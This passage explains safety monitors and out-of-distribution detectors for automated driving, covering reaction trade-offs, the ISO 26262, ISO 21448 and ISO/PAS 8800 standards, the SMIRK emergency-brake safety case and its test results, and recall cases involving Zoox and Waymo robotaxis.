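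The table compares five reactions for a car at 50 km/h. The five seconds for the driver are an assumption, and the other times follow from the frame rate or the braking.

| Reaction | Time and distance | Harm if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Discard one output | 0.1 s and 1.4 m at ten frames per second | The car loses one correct detection |
| Use an earlier or simpler estimate | Almost none to switch | The estimate is older or less accurate |
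| Slow to 30 km/h | 2.8 s and 31 m at a gentle 2 m/s² | A short delay, some risk from behind |
| Hand over to a driver | 5 s and 69 m | A needless interruption, and less trust in the next request |
| Stop | 2.3 s and 16 m at 6 m/s², or 6.9 s and 48 m at 2 m/s² | A possible rear-end collision, a blocked road |

Discarding an output makes sense if the detector may have reported something that isn't there. It doesn't help when the detector has missed an object, because the car then has even less information than before. In an emergency braking system, discarding a detection cancels the braking, so a false alarm from the monitor can leave a real pedestrian unprotected.

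How quickly an earlier estimate goes out of date depends on what it describes. In half a second, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s moves 0.75 m, and one running at 4 m/s moves 2 m, enough to step from the kerb into the car's path. The rotor of the electric motor described earlier turns 36° in a millisecond, so its last angle is useless unless the software also calculates how far the rotor has turned since. A simpler estimator avoids this problem if it runs all the time, as the physical model for the roll angle does. The clustering software in the Connected Dependability Cage is meant to do the same for object detection.

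Slowing down suits uncertain alarms because it gives time to gather more evidence and is easy to undo. At 30 km/h the car needs only 6 m to stop instead of 16 m. But slowing can be an inadequate response even when detection works. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, concerns Waymo vehicles that could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road and then slow without stopping. As an interim remedy, according to NHTSA, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its operations and updated its maps, which kept the cars away from such lanes.

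A handover takes too long to prevent an imminent collision. In the five seconds assumed here, the car travels 69 m, but a pedestrian four seconds away is only 56 m ahead. A handover is better suited to gradual changes, such as a rising share of unfamiliar frames as fog thickens. It also requires a driver who is awake and in the car. A robotaxi can only request help from a remote operator, and must do something safe while it waits.

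Stopping the car is the obvious last resort after an alarm, but it can itself cause a crash. In March 2025 the robotaxi company Zoox recalled software that could brake unnecessarily hard, in some cases because it wrongly anticipated a collision. NHTSA notes that such braking raises the risk of a rear-end collision. A stopped car can also get in the way. In July 2026 the top US vehicle safety official described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

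Under the alarm cost rule, each reaction needs its own threshold, but the right reaction also depends on what caused the alarm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli at the University of York, gives the example of a blurred road sign and a kind of sign the network has never seen. The blurred sign may become readable as the car gets closer, but the new kind will stay unfamiliar. The car cannot treat the two differently if the monitor outputs only "alarm".

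### Three standards for three kinds of problem

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes three documents that bear on monitors in road vehicles.

| Document | What it covers | Example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | A flipped bit corrupts an activation | 2018 edition current, third edition in draft |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficient performance without a malfunction | A working camera and network fail to recognise smoke | 2022 edition current, second edition in draft |
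| ISO/PAS 8800 | Both problems in AI systems | A learned monitor rejects correct detections of people in unfamiliar clothes | 2024 edition current, due for revision |

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software, but not how well a system performs when everything works as designed. Activation limits that catch flipped bits therefore fit naturally into an ISO 26262 design, but a pedestrian missed by a network on a fault-free chip is outside the standard's scope. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, a draft from the coming edition, sets requirements for supporting processes such as verification, change management and the qualification of software components. These matter for monitors because a new threshold or a retrained autoencoder is a change to a safety component. A twelve-week ballot on the draft began on 14 October 2026.

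ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also called ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers hazards that ISO 26262 leaves out, which arise because engineers specified a function badly or because the function doesn't perform well enough. Engineers following it look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or smoke, and judge whether the system's response to each is acceptable. If it isn't, they change the function, for instance by adding a monitor or restricting where the car may drive. They then test the known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. The standard doesn't cover deliberate attacks, so a monitor for painted lines or printed patches needs another justification.

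According to ISO, a working draft of the next edition has been under study since 3 July 2026. Its scope excludes functions of existing systems that have well-trusted development methods, such as stability control and airbags. This could leave a gap for virtual sensors, because stability control is an old function but a neural network that estimates the sideslip angle for it is new.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) helps to fill this gap. It gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to improve its performance, which ISO/PAS 8800 covers and ISO 21448 doesn't. It also covers AI used as a safety mechanism, so an autoencoder isn't exempt even if it only monitors another network. Its clauses cover performance measures, threshold design, data collection on the road, retraining and renewed approval.

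ISO/PAS 8800 does not set a recall or false-alarm rate for monitors. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much and change too quickly for detailed requirements on what makes the remaining risk acceptable. Each project therefore has to make its own argument that the risk is acceptable. The document is a publicly available specification, not a full international standard, and ISO has listed it as due for revision since 10 February 2026.

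### A safety case for an emergency brake

Such an argument usually takes the form of a safety case, which combines a chain of claims with documented evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a complete example, with software and data. SMIRK, the pedestrian emergency brake mentioned earlier, exists only in a driving simulator. The example is useful because its published numbers show how a safety case can succeed on paper while its monitor causes a serious problem.

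The argument starts from the requirement that the car brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The car can violate this by missing a pedestrian or by ghost braking, which means braking for something that isn't a pedestrian. The team rated a missed pedestrian as more harmful, but noted that the driver can still brake. A driver can do nothing about ghost braking, which can also be fatal.

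The stated environment is very simple. It is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Within it, SMIRK works as follows:

1. A radar detects an object and calculates the time to a collision.
2. If this is below four seconds, the detector YOLOv5 checks the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If YOLOv5 reports one, the autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
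4. A rule engine checks the detection for physical plausibility.
5. If both checks accept the detection, the car brakes with full force.

The autoencoder thus guards only against ghost braking. It never runs when YOLOv5 misses a pedestrian, and its alarm prevents the car from braking.

Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This worked for nightfall or heavy fog, but a traffic cone or similar object changed the score too little. They therefore gave it only the area around the detection, stretched to the usual proportions of a pedestrian. The autoencoder was still unreliable at close range, where it had few training examples, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 m away.

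#### Test results

Engineers who had not worked on the detector tested it on 208,884 simulated images. The training data did not include the people in these images (a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker) or the cubes and pyramids that served as false pedestrians.

| Requirement | Limit | YOLOv5 alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
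| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Images with a false detection, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row counts all images, including the few without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would reach only about 96%. YOLOv5 alone failed the third requirement, and the autoencoder fixed this by rejecting every cube and pyramid. Borg and colleagues conclude that the guarded system meets all the requirements.

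The last row is doubtful, however. Under the original requirement, 99% of five-frame sequences must have no more than one miss, so only 1% may fail. The test used a limit of 3%. The guarded system's failure rate was 2.3%, so it passed the test but did not meet the original requirement.

The guard also did more harm than is apparent from the averages. Within 80 m, it cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, or nine extra misses for each false detection removed. About half of the 330 false detections were children with inaccurate boxes, and the team points out that braking for them would have been right. If only the pyramids are counted as false detections, the ratio is closer to 17 extra misses for each one. All the extra misses were closer than 50 m.

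Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 were in images of the road worker, the only man in this test set. Children accounted for 203 and women for 13. YOLOv5 alone had missed the road worker in 54 images, and with the autoencoder the system missed him in 2,600, or 3.8%. The training data contained two men and a woman in office or casual clothes, so his work clothes probably made him an unfamiliar input. In the extra misses, YOLOv5 detected him correctly, but the monitor's false alarm cancelled the braking. The system was also required to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, but the 7% limit applied to all pedestrians together.

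SMIRK's rule for later frames could make such an error worse. Once the autoencoder has rejected an object, the system keeps treating it as an anomaly. If the road worker triggers a false alarm in the first frame, the car won't brake for him in later frames, even if he looks normal in them.

#### Driving tests and limits

The team also ran 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians and 13 with simple objects. SMIRK never braked for an object and braked for every pedestrian as soon as the time to collision fell below four seconds, but the car still hit two pedestrians. One began 20 m away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s and needed 21 m to stop even when braking at 6 m/s². The detector and monitor made no mistake in that case.

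Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Its simulated world contains only what programmers put there, so the images lack the dogs, bins and shadows that might fool a detector on a real road. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all the simple objects share another. The team hasn't worked out which parts of the argument would carry over to a real car, but expects data management and deployment to change most.

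### What an OOD detector has to prove about itself

The safety case for SMIRK sets measurable limits for the guarded system, but it requires the autoencoder only to reject false detections that don't resemble the training data. The York review recommends giving the monitor its own numerical target, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of calling for "a robust OOD detector". For SMIRK, engineers might have required the autoencoder to flag at least 99% of objects that aren't pedestrians and no more than 0.5% of the images of any type of pedestrian. The autoencoder would have failed that test because it flagged 3.8% of the images of the road worker.

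The value of such a target depends on the quality of the data behind it. The review lists four properties to check: the data should cover the whole ODD, contain nothing from outside it, have accurate labels, and be suitably balanced between and within classes. SMIRK's training set had an important imbalance, with three people representing all adults. Wrong labels also harm monitors. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested 20 OOD detection methods with unreliable training labels, performance dropped overall, in ways that were hard to predict.

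Engineers also need evidence about speed. Very few of the studies covered by the review report how long a detector takes, and even fewer give a worst case. The longest processing time in SMIRK's driving tests was 51.6 ms, within the 100 ms between frames. But this is only the longest time observed on one computer running one simulation. A safety argument needs an upper limit that holds in a car, where processing may take longer because the processor has other work to do.

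Engineers must keep all this evidence up to date. Hodge, Paterson and Habli argue that a lasting shift in the data, such as a new road layout, can require retraining the network and the monitor and revising the safety case.

#### Unfamiliar, inaccurate and unsafe

A car's safety case gives no assurance outside its stated conditions, so an alarm that the car has left them can be justified even when every output is correct. The review warns against equating "unfamiliar" with "unsafe", however, and such an alarm supports slowing down or asking for help more readily than an emergency stop.

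The review also calls for monitors that ignore details irrelevant to the task, such as the speed-limit sign that raised the autoencoder's score in the braking simulation. The goal is sensible, but someone has to know which details are irrelevant, and in traffic a detail that looks irrelevant may be the first sign of a hazard.

A monitor that is right 99% of the time can still be unsafe, because the 1% of situations it gets wrong may be the ones where an error kills someone. The review finds that most studies measure how unfamiliar data affects the network, but not how the resulting errors affect what the vehicle does. SMIRK's developers tested the whole system, but only in 38 scenarios and slightly varied repeats of them. At a miss rate of 3.8%, they could easily have tested the road worker a few times without seeing the problem.

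According to the review, detectors tuned to pick up differences as subtle as those between the cats and dogs in the earlier test also tend to react to harmless noise.

### Smoke at a fire scene

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) gives Zoox's account of an incident on 20 June 2026, when an empty Zoox robotaxi met heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. Nobody had closed off the scene with cones. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote operator, and the firefighters placed cones afterwards. Nobody was injured. Zoox found no other such event, but recalled the software on all 105 vehicles because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke.

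The filing doesn't describe the vehicle's monitors, so it can't show whether one failed. Rules about object size or speed would have helped little, because smoke hides objects, and a list of detected objects can pass every such rule even when some objects are missing. An input monitor would have been more likely to help, since thick smoke changes a large part of the image, much as fog does. But the monitors that Keser's group tested often missed light fog, so an input monitor might also miss a thin edge of smoke until the car was close.

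A comparison between sensors might also have raised an alarm. If smoke scatters light as fog does, it would disturb both the camera and the lidar, so their agreement would be weak evidence that either is right. Radar should be less affected and could detect a fire engine that the other two miss.

Timing matters as much as detection. A car at 50 km/h that spends one second confirming the smoke needs 62 m to stop if it then brakes gently, or 30 m if it brakes firmly. An alarm at the edge of the smoke is too late for either, and the car would stop among the firefighters. The best reaction is probably to slow down at the first weak sign of smoke, then stop before reaching it and call a remote operator. A false alarm over steam from a manhole would then delay the car by a few seconds.

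As an interim remedy before its new software was ready on 15 July, Zoox strengthened its existing measures for keeping vehicles away from active fires. If a control centre knows where a fire is, the car doesn't have to recognise smoke. This works only after someone has reported the fire and the message has reached the fleet.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway recall of June 2026 involved two different faults, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, Waymo vehicles failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. The filing attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards,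 failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

The filing doesn't describe the monitors on board, but an OOD detector seems unlikely to have caught either fault. Cones and road signs are common, and an image of a freeway with a row of cones looks much like other freeway images. The York review distinguishes signs from outside the ODD, signs too rare in the training data, and signs that were in the data but that the network failed to learn. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs might flag signs in the first two groups. If the closure signs belonged to the third, the monitor would have accepted them as familiar.

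A simple check that the planned path doesn't cross a line of cones could have caught some of the Bay Area cases. It would have raised an alarm if the software had detected the cones and still planned to drive between them. No monitor of the perception network could have helped in that situation, because the perception would have been correct and the decision wrong. If the software had not detected the cones, the path check would not have raised an alarm, because it depends on those detections.

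For the Phoenix cases, the most direct check would have been to compare the car's route with an up-to-date list of planned closures. The construction was arranged in advance, so this check could have revealed the conflict before the car reached the ramp, without reading the sign. It would miss emergency closures and raise a false alarm if road crews finished early. Such a false alarm does little harm, because the car can take another route instead of braking.

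The dates suggest adding a check across the whole fleet to the one on each car. Five vehicles made the same kind of mistake on one day and seven on another. A system that compared events across vehicles might have warned the later cars after the first mistake, if the events were far enough apart. The filing doesn't give the intervals between them. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events.

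The remedy combines several of these ideas. The new software recognises construction zones better and gives them higher priority, and Waymo changed its operations to identify planned closures. The car also slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and remote staff can give more help. Slowing down is a mild response to uncertain evidence, but it still takes distance on a freeway. Braking from 100 to 60 km/h at 2 m/s² takes 5.6 seconds and 123 m, and a full stop from 100 km/h would take 193 m.

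All vehicles capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June, but one of Waymo's two recalls in late November again concerned robotaxis that had entered closed freeway lanes.
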